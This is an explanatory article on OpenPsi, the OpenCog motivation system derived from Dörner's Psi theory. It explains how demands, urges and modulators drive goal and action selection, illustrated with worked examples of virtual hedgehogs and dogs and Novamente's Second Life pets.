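# OpenPsi: how OpenCog turned demands and modulators into goals and actions

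## Psi theory, OpenCog and what it means for motives to govern behavior

OpenPsi is the motivation component of OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as broadly capable as a person. It adapts Psi theory, which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed at the University of Bamberg in Germany. In Psi theory, a small set of needs drives behavior, and a few global settings shape how the mind perceives, thinks and acts. OpenCog's developers first used OpenPsi around 2011 to control characters in a game world. They later rebuilt it as a general engine for choosing among rules and connected it to animated and robotic characters from Hanson Robotics. Redesigns followed in 2025 and 2026, including work for Hyperon, the successor to the original OpenCog software.

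A program can have variables named energy, certainty or arousal that don't determine what it does. Its programmer may have written a script that runs regardless of their values, or an operator may be choosing the actions from a keyboard. So for every system that used OpenPsi, we need to establish whether the agent's needs and global settings determined its actions, or whether hand-written rules, scripts or people did.

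### Needs, urges and goals

*Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Ψ"), by Dörner, Schaub and Detje, explains the theory through a simulated creature called Ψ, a steam engine on wheels that roams an island of 45 places. It has to find oil to burn and water to boil, and falling rocks damage its shell at certain spots. It starts with no information about any of these locations.

Dörner and colleagues picture each need as a tank whose level should stay near a target mark. In the vocabulary that OpenPsi's developers use, the quantity in the tank is a demand: something internal, such as energy, that the agent tries to keep within a target range. An urge is the strength of the signal that a demand is off target. In Ψ a unit called a motivator adds up these deviation signals over time, and its activity is the logarithm of the running total:

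urge at time *t* = log (sum of the deviations up to *t*)

A large gap, or a small one that lasts, therefore produces a strong urge. The logarithm makes the urge rise steeply at first and then flatten, which keeps it within bounds.

Besides physiological needs for oil, water and an undamaged shell, Ψ has cognitive needs. Its certainty tank fills a little whenever events match an expectation and drains whenever they do not, whether or not the events are pleasant. A walker soaked by a thunderstorm he expected gains certainty. The competence tank fills when Ψ satisfies any need or changes something, and drains while a need stays unmet, so prolonged thirst lowers competence as well as water. For creatures that live in groups, Dörner and colleagues add a social need, affiliation, which smiles and other signs of acceptance satisfy. The list varies between versions of the theory, so anyone who builds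 an agent from it has to choose a set of needs. *PSI* (Dörner and Güss, 2013) uses five basic human needs.

In the original theory, a goal is a situation in which the agent can act to relieve an urge. Ψ starts with no goals. If it happens to drink at a puddle beside a hazel bush, its memory links the image of that place to the water motivator, and the place becomes a goal the next time water runs low. Places where Ψ took damage become situations to avoid. Memory links also strengthen with use and fade without it. Dörner and colleagues give a link a strength *s* between 0 and 1; each use changes it to (√*s* + *V*)², and each step of time to √(*s*² − *Z*), where *V* and *Z* are small constants. With *Z* at 0.02, a link of strength 0.9 loses about 0.01 in one step, while a link of strength 0.2 loses nearly 0.06. Ψ therefore retains knowledge it uses often and has to rediscover what it forgets.

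Several urges are usually active at once. A selector multiplies the strength of each urge by the expected chance of relieving it, and the urge with the largest product governs behavior. Moderate hunger can therefore outrank strong thirst when there is oil nearby and no known water. After this selection, Ψ searches its memory for a route to a suitable goal. If it finds none, it tries to assemble one from remembered fragments, and if that fails, it resorts to trial and error.

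In a run in a simplified world, Ψ nearly died of thirst in its first hundred time steps, then began to plan, and finally settled into a routine of moving between a place with oil and a place with water. Ψ then satisfied each need before it grew large, so each satisfaction was small and competence fell. This led Ψ to leave its usual route and explore, although the program contained no instruction to explore at that point.

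### Modulators, emotion and MicroPsi

Urges determine what Ψ pursues. A modulator is a global parameter that changes how it perceives, plans and acts along the way, and OpenPsi took over versions of the following:

- Activation is general readiness to act. It rises with the number and strength of active urges.
- Resolution level is the precision with which the agent compares things. At a low level, planning is quick and coarse, and Ψ may treat a place that merely resembles its goal as the goal.
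- Selection threshold is resistance to distraction. A high threshold keeps the agent on its current task, at the price of missed opportunities and unnoticed dangers.
- Securing rate, or sampling rate, is how often the agent breaks off to check its surroundings. Falling certainty raises it, and at very low certainty Ψ does almost nothing else.

Dörner and colleagues hold that words such as anger and fear name configurations of these parameters together with the state of the urges. Ψ has no separate emotion module. In their example, Ψ meets an unexpected obstacle on the way to water, so certainty falls and activation rises. If competence is middling, Ψ attacks the obstacle rather blindly, because high activation has lowered the resolution level. If competence is low, Ψ flees or watches from a distance. If competence is very high, activation stays moderate and Ψ calmly investigates.

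Joscha Bach turned the theory into a software architecture, MicroPsi, first between 2003 and 2007 and again from 2012. Researchers could use it to build agents, run them in simulated worlds and control robots. In *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, Bach (2016) defines the terms more neatly. An urge plus a goal situation makes a motive, and the selected motive becomes the agent's intention. His list of needs includes aesthetics and conformity to one's own internalized norms, which the steam engine lacks. He also describes emotions as settings. Anxiety combines uncertainty, low competence and arousal (his word for activation) with frequent checks of the surroundings, while anger combines a blocked goal with high arousal, low resolution and a high selection threshold. A later version of MicroPsi computes the strength of an urge as *ω*(1 − *v*)², where *v* is how full the need is, from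 0 to 1, and *ω* is its weight. Small shortfalls therefore produce very weak urges: with a weight of 1, a need that is nine-tenths full produces an urge of 0.01, while a half-full one produces 0.25. That version also treats urgency separately from strength, because the agent may have only a short time to satisfy a weak need.

How well any of this describes people is uncertain. Dörner and colleagues concede that a plausible resemblance is a soft test, and say the best test is predicting how humans behave in the same artificial worlds. Frank Ritter, who edited the series in which Bach's book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* appeared, described the book's models as theoretical explorations, not validated cognitive models. OpenPsi's developers could borrow a mechanism from this work, but not evidence that an agent with that mechanism would behave like a person.

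### OpenCog and the form of its rules

OpenCog began in 2008, when its developers released code from an earlier proprietary system. Its principal designer, Ben Goertzel, lays out a complete architecture for the project in *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) and describes the behavior he expects from a full implementation after suitable experience and education. Because the paper describes a design, it is not evidence of what the code did.

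At the center of OpenCog is the Atomspace, a graph database. Its elements, called Atoms, hold knowledge, rules and the current state of the agent. An Atom can carry a truth value, a pair of numbers for how strongly a statement holds and how confident the system is in it. It can also carry a short-term importance (STI), a number for how much attention the Atom should receive now. Other components work on this shared store:

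- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is a reasoning system that derives new statements from old ones and computes their truth values.
- MOSES is a program learner that evolves small programs to fit a task.
- The pattern matcher searches the Atomspace for structures that fit a query, for example every rule whose conditions hold at the moment.

Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, observed that Psi theory had made little impression on emotion modeling in computer science because Dörner had formulated it within psychology. They put part of it into formal terms and took some technical ideas from MicroPsi. In *OpenPsi* (2013) the group applied such a model to a virtual robot in a game. The knowledge such an agent acts on takes a general form in OpenCog:

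context ∧ procedure → goal

The rule means that if the context holds and the agent carries out the procedure, the agent will tend to achieve the goal. The rule's truth value measures how dependable this connection is. For example, the rule that eating satisfies the energy goal when food is within reach might have a strength of 0.9. OpenCog uses "goal" slightly differently from Dörner's Psi theory, where a goal is a place or situation. In OpenCog, it is any state the agent tries to bring about, usually the satisfaction of a demand.

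Dörner's creature stores its knowledge in a similar three-part unit: a condition, an action, and the situation to expect afterwards. The expected situation can serve as the condition of the next unit, which is how Ψ builds routes. An OpenPsi rule links the action directly to the goal. This makes a single choice easy to compute, but a plan of several steps needs an additional mechanism to join the rules.

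The context part of the rule has caused problems. On the project's mailing list, in the thread *OpenPsi review*, developers discussed how to separate the context conditions from the actions, since the code mixed the two. The code also assumed that if an action serves one goal in one rule and another goal in a second rule, it serves both whenever it runs. A developer questioned this assumption in a 2019 issue report, *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect*, pointing out that the same action can affect goals very differently in different contexts. For example, eating helps the energy goal when the food is fresh but may harm the agent when it is not, and a rule captures that difference only if its context specifies whether the food is fresh.

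### When a motive governs an action

A motive governs an action if changing a demand or a modulator, with everything else fixed, would change which action runs. Write the agent's choice as a function

action = *f*(demands, modulators, context, rules)

and the test is to vary the demands or modulators alone, within the range they can really take, and see whether the output changes. Ψ at the obstacle passes. The obstacle and Ψ's memories can stay the same, and a different level of competence turns attack into flight.

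An invented agent shows where the difficulties lie. A simulated hedgehog stands at a fork with beetles under a log on one side and an unfamiliar path on the other. It has an energy demand and a certainty demand, and a rule for each:

- beetles in reach ∧ eat → energy satisfied (strength 0.9)
- unfamiliar path ∧ walk along it → certainty satisfied (strength 0.6)

Suppose its program multiplies each urge by the strength of the matching rule and runs the action with the higher score. (OpenPsi's own formulas are more involved.)

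**The hedgehog's choice of action changes with its demands and modulators.** Walking uses up energy, eating restores it, and new sights alter certainty. With an energy urge of 0.2 and a certainty urge of 0.5, eating scores 0.18 and exploring 0.30, so the hedgehog explores. Later, the energy urge has risen to 0.5 and the certainty urge is unchanged. Eating now scores 0.45, so the hedgehog turns back to the log. The selection threshold, a modulator, can also change this choice. If it requires a rival action to beat the current one by 0.2, eating needs a score above 0.50, so the hedgehog keeps walking.

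**The rule selector chooses the action, but its demands are fixed.** Now the programmer has set both urges to 0.5, and no code updates them. The program still compares scores and responds to context, so the hedgehog explores if the beetles are taken away. But when beetles are in reach it always eats, however much it has already eaten, because nothing that happens to it changes its urges. Read literally, the test might still pass this agent, since the hedgehog would explore if someone lowered the energy urge to 0.2. But the constant records the programmer's ranking of eating above exploring, and a sorted list of rules would produce the same behavior. For the agent's motives to govern in the full sense, events in its own life have to change its demands.

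**A script or a person decides.** The program sends the hedgehog to the log every ten minutes, or somebody at a keyboard does. An energy variable may still rise and fall in the background. If it makes the animal's ears droop, the demand governs the ears, but the choice between eating and exploring stays the same whatever the variable's value.

These three hedgehogs can look identical from the outside for quite a while. A video of one eating when it ought to be hungry is weak evidence for any of them. A log of demands and actions is somewhat better, though both may be responding to the same outside event. Strong evidence comes from a trial that changes only the demand or the modulator, or from source code that shows an unbroken path from the changing value to the choice.

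Motives can govern an agent's behavior even when programmers wrote the material it uses. Dörner and colleagues wrote every sentence that Ψ utters, including its complaints that a task is too hard, but Ψ's internal state selects the sentence according to its needs. At a higher level of competence, the complaint would not appear. A robot with a scripted greeting might likewise choose by its demands whether to greet anyone. The same robot could also give a lecture in which no demand had any part, so the test has to be applied to each action separately.

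## The 2011 game-character design: from demands and modulators to a chosen goal

Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller set out how Psi theory could work inside OpenCog in a ten-page conference paper in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). OpenPsi already controlled game characters, including a virtual dog, and the paper takes its examples from that kind of world, where an agent plays with blocks, meets people and earns rewards from teachers. The paper describes the mechanism in words, without equations for demands, urges or modulators. Cai and his colleagues aimed to match each concept of Psi theory with something in OpenCog, and several of the matches are proposals for how a connection could work. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013) describe some of the same steps at greater length in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, as part of a design for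 the whole of OpenCog.

In each cycle, the program measures the demands and turns any shortfall into importance for a goal. That importance spreads to subgoals. The program then looks for procedures likely to achieve the important goals, runs one or more of them, and measures the demands again.

### Measuring the demands

Each demand is an Atom. A small program, written in C++ or Combo, a LISP-like language, recomputes the Atom's truth value as the agent's situation changes. The 2011 paper gives five examples from the game: alertness, perceived novelty, internal novelty, reward from teachers, and social stimulus.

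The five example demands for game characters have little in common with the steam engine's oil and water. The paper also lists competence, certainty and affiliation among the ideas it takes from Psi theory, but none of the five examples has those names. Social stimulus and teachers' rewards partly overlap with affiliation, but novelty matches none of the three. Dörner's creature explored because its competence fell, while a game character explores because its programmers gave it a demand for novelty. The character's demands can still govern its choice, but its exploring is less surprising.

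A demand's target range may shift over time or as the agent develops. The simplest formula for the urge, invented here because the paper has none, is

urge = max(0, *L* − *d*, *d* − *H*)

where *d* is the current level of the demand, and *L* and *H* are the lower and upper ends of its range. With a range from 0.6 to 0.9, a level of 0.45 produces an urge of 0.15, a level of 0.7 produces none, and a level of 0.95 produces an urge of 0.05. The upper end matters for something like social stimulus, of which an agent can have too much.

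*Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) gives a formula for a different simulation based on Psi theory:

need strength = max(0, set point − current value) × *w*

Here each need has a single set point, only a shortfall counts, and *w* is a fixed weight: 3 for avoiding pain, 2 for energy, and 1 each for affiliation, certainty and competence. An energy shortfall of 0.3 therefore counts as much as an affiliation shortfall of 0.6. The paper justifies the weights by arguing that shortfalls alone are a poor guide, since eating should usually come before socializing. Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller give no such weights for the game characters. But a programmer who wants some demands to outrank others has to specify the ranking somewhere, and it then influences every later choice.

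### From an urge to a goal

OpenPsi has a top-level goal for each demand, which the developers call an Ubergoal. The Ubergoal for novelty, for example, is "Experience and learn new things". The Atom for an Ubergoal carries two numbers. Its truth value, which the program derives from the demand, measures how well the agent is meeting the goal. Its short-term importance (STI) measures how urgent the goal is now. The 2011 paper also calls the Ubergoal an "urge", which is confusing because the STI is closer to what Dörner means by that word.

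An Ubergoal whose demand is within range has a short-term importance (STI) of zero. In a lively environment, for example, the novelty goal's STI is zero and the agent spends no effort looking for new things. If the environment becomes monotonous, the goal's STI rises and the agent puts more resources into finding something new. Each Ubergoal also has a separate long-term importance, which stays at its maximum so that OpenCog never deletes the goal while it is satisfied.

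Urgency also depends on how far back the program looks. Goertzel and colleagues explain that an Ubergoal's truth value is usually the average satisfaction of its demand over some period. In symbols,

*G*(*t*) = [*s*(*t*) + *s*(*t* − 1) + … + *s*(*t* − *T* + 1)] / *T*

where *s* is the satisfaction of the demand at each step, from 0 to 1, and *T* is the number of steps in the average. Suppose the agent had plenty of novelty for eight steps (*s* = 1) and then none for two (*s* = 0). Averaged over the last two steps, satisfaction is 0 and the goal looks desperate. Averaged over all ten it is 0.8, and the agent has little to worry about. Goertzel and colleagues suggest giving one demand several Ubergoals with different periods, such as current novelty and long-term novelty. In their example, an agent can please a person called Bob by showing him something now, or it can study first and surprise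 him much more later. They offer no general solution to that trade-off. Whoever sets the averaging periods has already tilted it one way or the other.

Top-level goals are too general to act on, so the next step is to find more specific ones. The 2011 paper describes STI flowing from "get reward from teachers" to "get reward from Bob" and on to "make an interesting structure with blocks". This flow corresponds to motive selection in Psi theory. At this point the agent has chosen the goals that will guide its search for actions, but it has not yet acted.

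Probabilistic Logic Networks, OpenCog's reasoning system, infers subgoals by looking for conditions that make an existing goal more likely to succeed. In an example from the 2013 book, the agent learns that its novelty goal is well satisfied whenever Bob gives it a picture. The agent stores this as an "attraction", a link that compares how strongly the goal follows when the condition holds and when it doesn't. Getting a picture from Bob then becomes a subgoal. If the game were always full of new sights, the attraction would be weak and the subgoal would not be worth having.

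A component called Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) distributes STI among Atoms like a currency with a fixed total, so attention given to one Atom has to come from others. OpenCog attends only to a limited number of top-ranked Atoms at any time. An urge therefore has to be strong relative to everything else the agent is attending to if it is to influence action. A moderate need for company might guide action on a quiet afternoon but have no effect in a crowded scene.

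STI does two jobs here, and they don't quite agree. Goertzel and colleagues define it for Atoms in general as a probability:

STI(*A*) = P(*A* will be useful in the near future)

That makes sense for a fact about blocks, but the 2011 paper uses an Ubergoal's STI to mean urgency. An agent that has been alone for a long time in an empty world has a very urgent social goal and almost no chance of satisfying it. Dörner's selector multiplies each urge by the expected chance of relieving it before picking a motive. The 2011 description of motive selection doesn't include this step. Chances of success appear later, in the truth values of the rules that connect procedures to goals. An OpenPsi agent could therefore devote most of its attention to a goal it can't achieve, where Ψ would have turned to a more promising one. Attention spreading might correct this over time, but the 2011 paper doesn't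 explain how.

### From a goal to an action, and back to the demands

OpenPsi uses its rules to select procedures, which may contain many individual actions. In an example rule from Goertzel and colleagues, the context is that the agent is near Bob, the procedure is to ask him, "Show me a picture," and the goal is external novelty. If the context holds now and the rule's truth value is high, a process called GoalFulfillment adds the procedure to a pool of candidates. Candidates have to look good compared with the alternatives the agent knows and those it could reasonably expect to discover by reasoning.

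A separate component, the ExecutionManager, decides which candidates to run, looking for procedures that can run together without interfering with each other. For example, an agent building something to please Bob might place blocks and glance at him for approval, provided it can place blocks without constantly watching them. The phrase "chosen goal" is therefore a simplification, since OpenPsi spreads attention unevenly over several goals and may serve more than one at once, whereas Dörner's selector gives control to one urge. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel describes the choice of procedures as probabilistic. In such a system, changing a demand changes the odds of an action, so a fair test of whether the demand governs the action would have to compare many runs.

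When the agent has no procedure for a task, it has to plan. In the 2011 paper's example, the agent has seen a picture of a pyramid and wants to copy it in blocks. It can pick up and place single blocks but has no procedure for the whole job. A very inexperienced agent would try construction procedures half at random until one worked, using either MOSES, OpenCog's evolutionary program learner, or hill climbing, which keeps making small changes that improve the result. A more experienced agent would reason from structures it had already built and plan to lay the base, then add layers, each a little smaller than the one below.

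After the procedure runs, the demand programs recompute their values. If Bob produced a picture, perceived novelty goes up, the urgency of the novelty goal falls, and another goal may take over on the next pass. OpenPsi also computes a quantity called pleasure by comparing the Ubergoals' actual satisfaction with the level the agent expected. If the agent expected 0.8 and got 0.6, pleasure would be low (−0.2 if the program simply subtracts).

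Pleasure is the only quantity in the OpenPsi part of the paper with no stated use. In Psi theory, as the paper summarizes it, pleasure drives learning by strengthening the links between a goal and the whole chain of actions that led to it. The OpenPsi version includes only the comparison. A programmer could connect pleasure to the truth values of the rules, and in 2021 Goertzel described reinforcement as updating those truth values. Without such a connection, pleasure would be measured but have no effect.

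The design thus has a complete path on paper from a demand to an action, but actions can also start without a demand. The 2011 paper distinguishes OpenCog's goal-oriented activity from its "spontaneous" activity, in which ECAN spreads importance from Atom to Atom by association and whatever becomes important enough can trigger thought or action. A dog that has just seen a ball might fetch it because "ball" and "fetch" are closely linked in the Atomspace, even if no demand is out of range. To tell whether the dog's demands led it to fetch the ball, an observer would have to trace where the importance came from.

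People also supply the demands at the top of the path. In his 2021 paper, Goertzel has human creators provide the basic drives at first, and he thinks the system should perhaps be able to modify them eventually. As one way to do this, the 2013 book suggests that the agent could consider promoting an Atom to an Ubergoal if the Atom keeps receiving requests from other goals over a long period. But the book also says that the science of how a set of top-level goals would change in this way "basically does not exist at the moment".

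### Where each modulator enters

OpenPsi takes four modulators from Dörner: activation, resolution level, selection threshold and certainty. The certainty modulator sets how hard the agent tries to obtain definite knowledge, and corresponds roughly to the securing rate in other versions of the theory. It differs from the certainty demand, which concerns how confident the agent is in its knowledge.

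The paper contains no equation for updating the modulators each cycle. For activation, which in Dörner's theory rises with the urges, a program could use

activation = *a*₀ + *c* × (average urge)

where *a*₀ is the agent's default and *c* sets how strongly its urges stir it up. (This formula is invented too.) The authors do mention defaults. They suggest that agents with different default values and ranges for their modulators would have different personalities. If a program kept the defaults and never updated them, two dogs could differ in character, but neither would ever become agitated or calm down.

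The paper is more specific about what each modulator acts on:

| Modulator | Where it enters | Effect on the goal the agent pursues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection threshold | Adds STI to the goals that had the most in the previous cycle | Direct |
| Activation | Adds STI to procedures with certain properties, such as physical movement or a quick finish | Can change which goal's procedure runs |
| Certainty | Changes how much inference, pattern mining and concept creation insist on certain conclusions | Indirect, through the subgoals and plans the agent derives |
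| Resolution level | Changes the effort spent on perceptual data | Indirect, through the contexts the agent recognizes |

Activation can change which procedure a character chooses without changing the importance of its goals. Suppose two virtual dogs have the same urges, which give a novelty goal an importance of 0.30 and a social goal 0.28. Each dog can build something new with blocks, which has a 0.8 chance of satisfying the novelty goal, or chase a player, which has a 0.7 chance of satisfying the social goal. A procedure's score is the importance of its goal times the chance of success, plus 0.12 times activation if the procedure is quick and physical, like chasing. These numbers and the scoring rule are made up for illustration. Building scores 0.24 whatever the activation. In a placid dog with an activation of 0.2, chasing scores 0.196 + 0.024 = 0.22, so the dog builds. In an excitable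 dog with an activation of 0.9, chasing scores 0.196 + 0.108 = 0.304, so the dog chases the player.

This depends on GoalFulfillment letting a procedure's importance bias its choice. Goertzel and colleagues make that optional in the 2013 book, writing that GoalFulfillment "may" do so. If a programmer leaves it out, activation still adds STI to quick procedures, but the STI does not affect which of them GoalFulfillment selects.

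Certainty and resolution level act earlier, on inference and perception. An agent that accepts doubtful conclusions might adopt "get a picture from Bob" as a subgoal after a single success, while a stricter one would wait for more evidence. An agent with a low resolution level might not notice that Bob is there, so it would not apply the rule about asking him. In Dörner's theory a low resolution level also makes planning coarse, but the 2011 paper connects resolution level only to perception. None of the four modulators directly sets how many steps ahead the agent plans. Certainty comes closest, because planning relies on inference, and a lower standard of evidence allows less certain steps.

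*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes a later design, built on OpenPsi, in which needs determine what the agent pursues and modulators determine how. The 2011 design fits this division only loosely, because its modulators can also affect which goal an action serves. No modulator creates or deletes an Ubergoal, but the selection threshold adds to the importance of goals, and activation can switch control to a procedure that serves a different goal.

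These parts of the 2011 paper are worded as a specification. The modulators "may" be Atoms of a certain kind, activation "may" work by passing STI to procedures, and developers "must" build the modulators into the various processes. The game characters are evidence that some version of OpenPsi ran, but the paper doesn't establish which of the four connections existed in the running code.

### Two competing demands over eight steps

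An agent with two urges of nearly equal strength can keep switching between motives, a problem that *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* calls "motive fluttering". The selection threshold is meant to prevent this. A small example, again with invented numbers, shows its effect.

A virtual dog lives in a field with a pile of unfamiliar blocks at one end and a player at the other. Its demands for novelty and social stimulus should both stay at 0.70 or above. When it explores the blocks, novelty rises by 0.10 and social stimulus falls by 0.05. When it plays with the player, social stimulus rises by 0.10 and novelty falls by 0.05. Crossing the field takes one step, during which both demands fall by 0.05. The dog starts at the blocks with novelty at 0.40 and social stimulus at 0.42.

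At each step the program gives every goal an importance:

importance = urge + *θ*, if the goal was the most important one in the previous step and its urge is above zero

importance = urge, otherwise

The symbol *θ* is the extra STI from the selection threshold. The condition about the urge follows the 2011 paper, in which a goal whose demand is within range has no STI. The table gives the levels of the two demands at the start of each step, novelty first, and what the dog then does.

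| Step | Levels with *θ* = 0 | Action | Levels with *θ* = 0.20 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.42 | explores blocks | 0.40, 0.42 | explores blocks |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.37 | crosses to player | 0.50, 0.37 | explores blocks |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.32 | plays | 0.60, 0.32 | crosses to player |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.42 | crosses to blocks | 0.55, 0.27 | plays |
| 5 | 0.35, 0.37 | explores blocks | 0.50, 0.37 | plays |
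| 6 | 0.45, 0.32 | crosses to player | 0.45, 0.47 | plays |
| 7 | 0.40, 0.27 | plays | 0.40, 0.57 | plays |
| 8 | 0.35, 0.37 | crosses to blocks | 0.35, 0.67 | crosses to blocks |

Both dogs choose the blocks at first because the novelty urge (0.30) is slightly above the social urge (0.28). At step 2 the novelty urge is 0.20 and the social urge is 0.33. The dog without a threshold switches to the social goal and sets off across the field. For the dog with the threshold, an extra 0.20 raises the importance of the novelty goal to 0.40, so it stays for another step. By step 3 its novelty urge is down to 0.10 and its social urge is up to 0.38. Even with the extra 0.20, novelty reaches only 0.30, so the dog goes to the player. It stays with the player until step 8, when its novelty urge exceeds its social urge by more than 0.20.

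The dog without a threshold spends half its time walking. Every four steps it explores once, plays once and crosses the field twice, and both demands fall by a net 0.05. After eight steps, novelty is at 0.30 and social stimulus at 0.32, and both will keep falling. The dog with a threshold also ends with novelty at 0.30, but its social stimulus is at 0.62. If it continues, it will spend the next four steps at the blocks and bring novelty into its target range at the end of step 12.

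The goal that was most important last time gets a bonus to its importance, which helps it stay the most important and get the bonus again. In the example, this loop ends because acting on a goal shrinks its urge. If acting on the goal didn't help, perhaps because the player had stopped responding, the dog's social urge would stay high and the bonus would keep the dog sitting there. Only a strongly growing urge for something else would make it switch goals.

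A high threshold would do little harm in this field because nothing sudden happens there. It could do harm if the dog had a third demand, to avoid pain. With *θ* at 0.60 and a social urge of 0.20, playing has an importance of 0.80, so a pain urge of 0.50 can't interrupt it. The weights in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* would solve this case by multiplying the pain urge by 3, which raises it to 1.50, enough to interrupt playing. A programmer could also lower the threshold when something unexpected happens. In either case, the dog's behavior depends on constants that somebody chose as well as on its changing demands.

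### The parts of Psi theory that OpenPsi left out

In Dörner's theory, the agent stores everything it knows in clusters of five artificial neurons called quads, which form networks for sensation, motor control and motivation. OpenPsi uses neither the quads nor these networks. It keeps general knowledge, such as the fact that tall structures often fall down, in the Atomspace. Procedures for picking up blocks of different shapes have their own repository, the layout of a room is in a spatial store, and the order of past events is in a temporal one. Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller maintain that the motivational side of the theory doesn't depend on how the agent stores its knowledge.

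This seems right for the basic loop. The dog in the field needed levels, urges and a way to compare them, and it would make no difference whether those numbers were stored in neurons or in a database. The argument is weaker for modulators. The paper notes that the learning methods in Psi and MicroPsi are simple and closely tied to quads, so the parts of those systems work together fairly naturally. OpenCog's methods are more powerful and more varied, and getting them to cooperate takes deliberate engineering. A parameter such as resolution level has to reach each method separately, in a form suited to it. If a developer leaves one out, that process runs the same way whether the agent is calm or frantic.

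OpenCog replaced other parts of Psi theory with its own mechanisms. Psi's HyPercept algorithm perceives by forming hypotheses and checking them, and OpenCog follows a similar principle with quite different algorithms. The "mental stage" on which Dörner's agent imagines things corresponds to OpenCog's internal simulation world. Psi's planner is a simple hill climber, since the theory assumes that most everyday planning is easy once an agent has the right goals and perceives the right things. OpenCog instead ties planning to its probabilistic reasoning, which can handle harder problems but makes the quality of the agent's behavior depend on a large inference system. An observer may therefore learn little about the agent's motives from its failure to reach a goal.

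OpenPsi also drops the fixed order in which Dörner's agent looks for actions, from known routines to improvisation. OpenCog has the same options, but ECAN's attention values determine which it tries and when. The fixed order has the advantage that a thirsty agent beside a known puddle drinks before it starts looking for a new plan. OpenPsi has to get the same result from the attention values, and if these are badly tuned, an agent might start a long search for a plan when it already has a procedure that works.

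The last omission affects the demand for certainty, which in Dörner's theory depends on the expectations that his three-part units supply. OpenCog can also represent an expected situation, but an OpenPsi rule does not require one. An agent may therefore know that asking Bob for a picture tends to satisfy its novelty goal without expecting Bob to do anything in particular. To give such an agent a certainty demand in Dörner's sense, a programmer would have to add predictions about events and a process that checks them.

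## Virtual pets and a simulated robot: what the virtual-world work showed

Ben Goertzel's company Novamente, which donated much of OpenCog's original code, was building virtual dogs by 2008, three years before OpenPsi's game characters of 2011 included one. Novamente's dogs learned tricks and had moods and personalities, but a different system controlled them, using hand-written rules about how dogs behave. The experiments on OpenPsi itself appeared in papers of 2012 and 2013.

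### How a pet learned a trick

Novamente's dogs lived in Second Life, an online world where people control animated figures called avatars. The company's work featured at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis in March 2008, where Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues presented a teaching method called imitative-reinforcement-corrective learning in *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents* (2008). Novamente planned to release its program to users of worlds like Second Life later that year, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008).

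Suppose a teacher wants the dog to fetch a ball. The method would work roughly as follows:

1. The teacher's avatar walks to the ball, picks it up and brings it back. The software keeps this demonstration as an example of the behavior it should produce.
2. A learning program generates candidate procedures, such as "go to the ball, grab it, go to the teacher". It estimates how good each one is by comparing it with the demonstration.
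3. The dog tries out a candidate, and the teacher gives feedback on how well it did.
4. If the dog goes wrong halfway through, the teacher can correct it on the spot.
5. The learning program uses the results to search for a better candidate.

A computer can quickly compare many candidates with a demonstration, but every attempt in front of a teacher takes up the teacher's time. The developers could switch the search between hill climbing and an evolutionary method.

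A second paper, for the 2008 AISB convention in Aberdeen, describes the dogs' emotions and personalities. Goertzel, Pennachin and Araujo de Souza report that people had taught the dogs to fetch and deliver objects, go to particular places and dance. They call these trials successful but give no success rates or numbers of attempts.

This kind of learning teaches a virtual dog a new procedure but doesn't give the dog a reason to use it. The teacher picks the trick, and the teacher's reward serves as a score for a candidate program. In the 2011 OpenPsi design, reward from teachers is instead one of the agent's demands, so an agent that hasn't been praised for a while could seek praise.

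### What a pet did when nobody was teaching it

The dogs also explored, slept, barked and played without being told to. Their control software, the Virtual Animal Brain, was a simplified version of Novamente's larger AI system. It stored knowledge as Atoms, as OpenCog does, and used hard-coded probabilistic rules to choose behavior the dogs had not been taught. Learning such rules from experience was planned for later.

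The rules connect emotions, personality traits and actions. The emotions come from a theory by the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, which classifies emotions by what they are reactions to. Each dog has a fixed value for each personality trait. Some traits, such as ill-will and morality, set how much the dog indulges in certain emotions. Others come from the developers' own analysis of dogs: aggressiveness, curiosity, playfulness, friendliness, fearfulness and obedience. Another parameter, emotional expressiveness, sets how intense an emotion must be before the dog shows it.

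Three of the published rules, in slightly simplified notation, are:

- aggressiveness ∧ *X* is near ∧ *X* is not a friend → anger toward *X* (high)
- aggressiveness ∧ anger toward *X* → bark at *X* (very high)
- aggressiveness ∧ anger toward *X* → nip *X* (middle)

The word in brackets is the strength of the rule, on a scale of seven levels from 0 to 1. In the simplest version of the calculation, the program multiplies the rule's conditions and its strength together. The values in this example are invented. "Middle" is 0.5, "high" is 0.8 and "very high" is 0.9. When a stranger walks up to a dog with an aggressiveness of 0.9, the dog's anger is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Barking then scores 0.9 × 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.58 and nipping scores 0.9 × 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.32, so the dog is more likely to bark than to nip. For a dog with an aggressiveness of 0.1, anger is only 0.08 and barking scores less than 0.01.

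Multiplying the values of a rule's conditions puts rules with many conditions at a disadvantage. Two conditions at 0.8 each give 0.64, but four give 0.41. The developers therefore rescaled the values according to the number of conditions. When several rules support the same action, the program merges their results into one estimate.

Emotions are both conditions and results in the rules, which makes the behavior less mechanical than a list of reactions. For example, an aggressive dog that is neither happy nor angry becomes bored. Boredom makes it slightly angry, anger toward somebody makes it bark, and barking while angry makes it happy. Its mood can change without anyone provoking it, and each change alters what it is likely to do next.

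The dogs could also pursue goals, which were emotional states. If the goal was excitement, the program listed the actions that its rules connected with excitement, directly or through one intermediate step. It then estimated the chance that each would work in the current situation.

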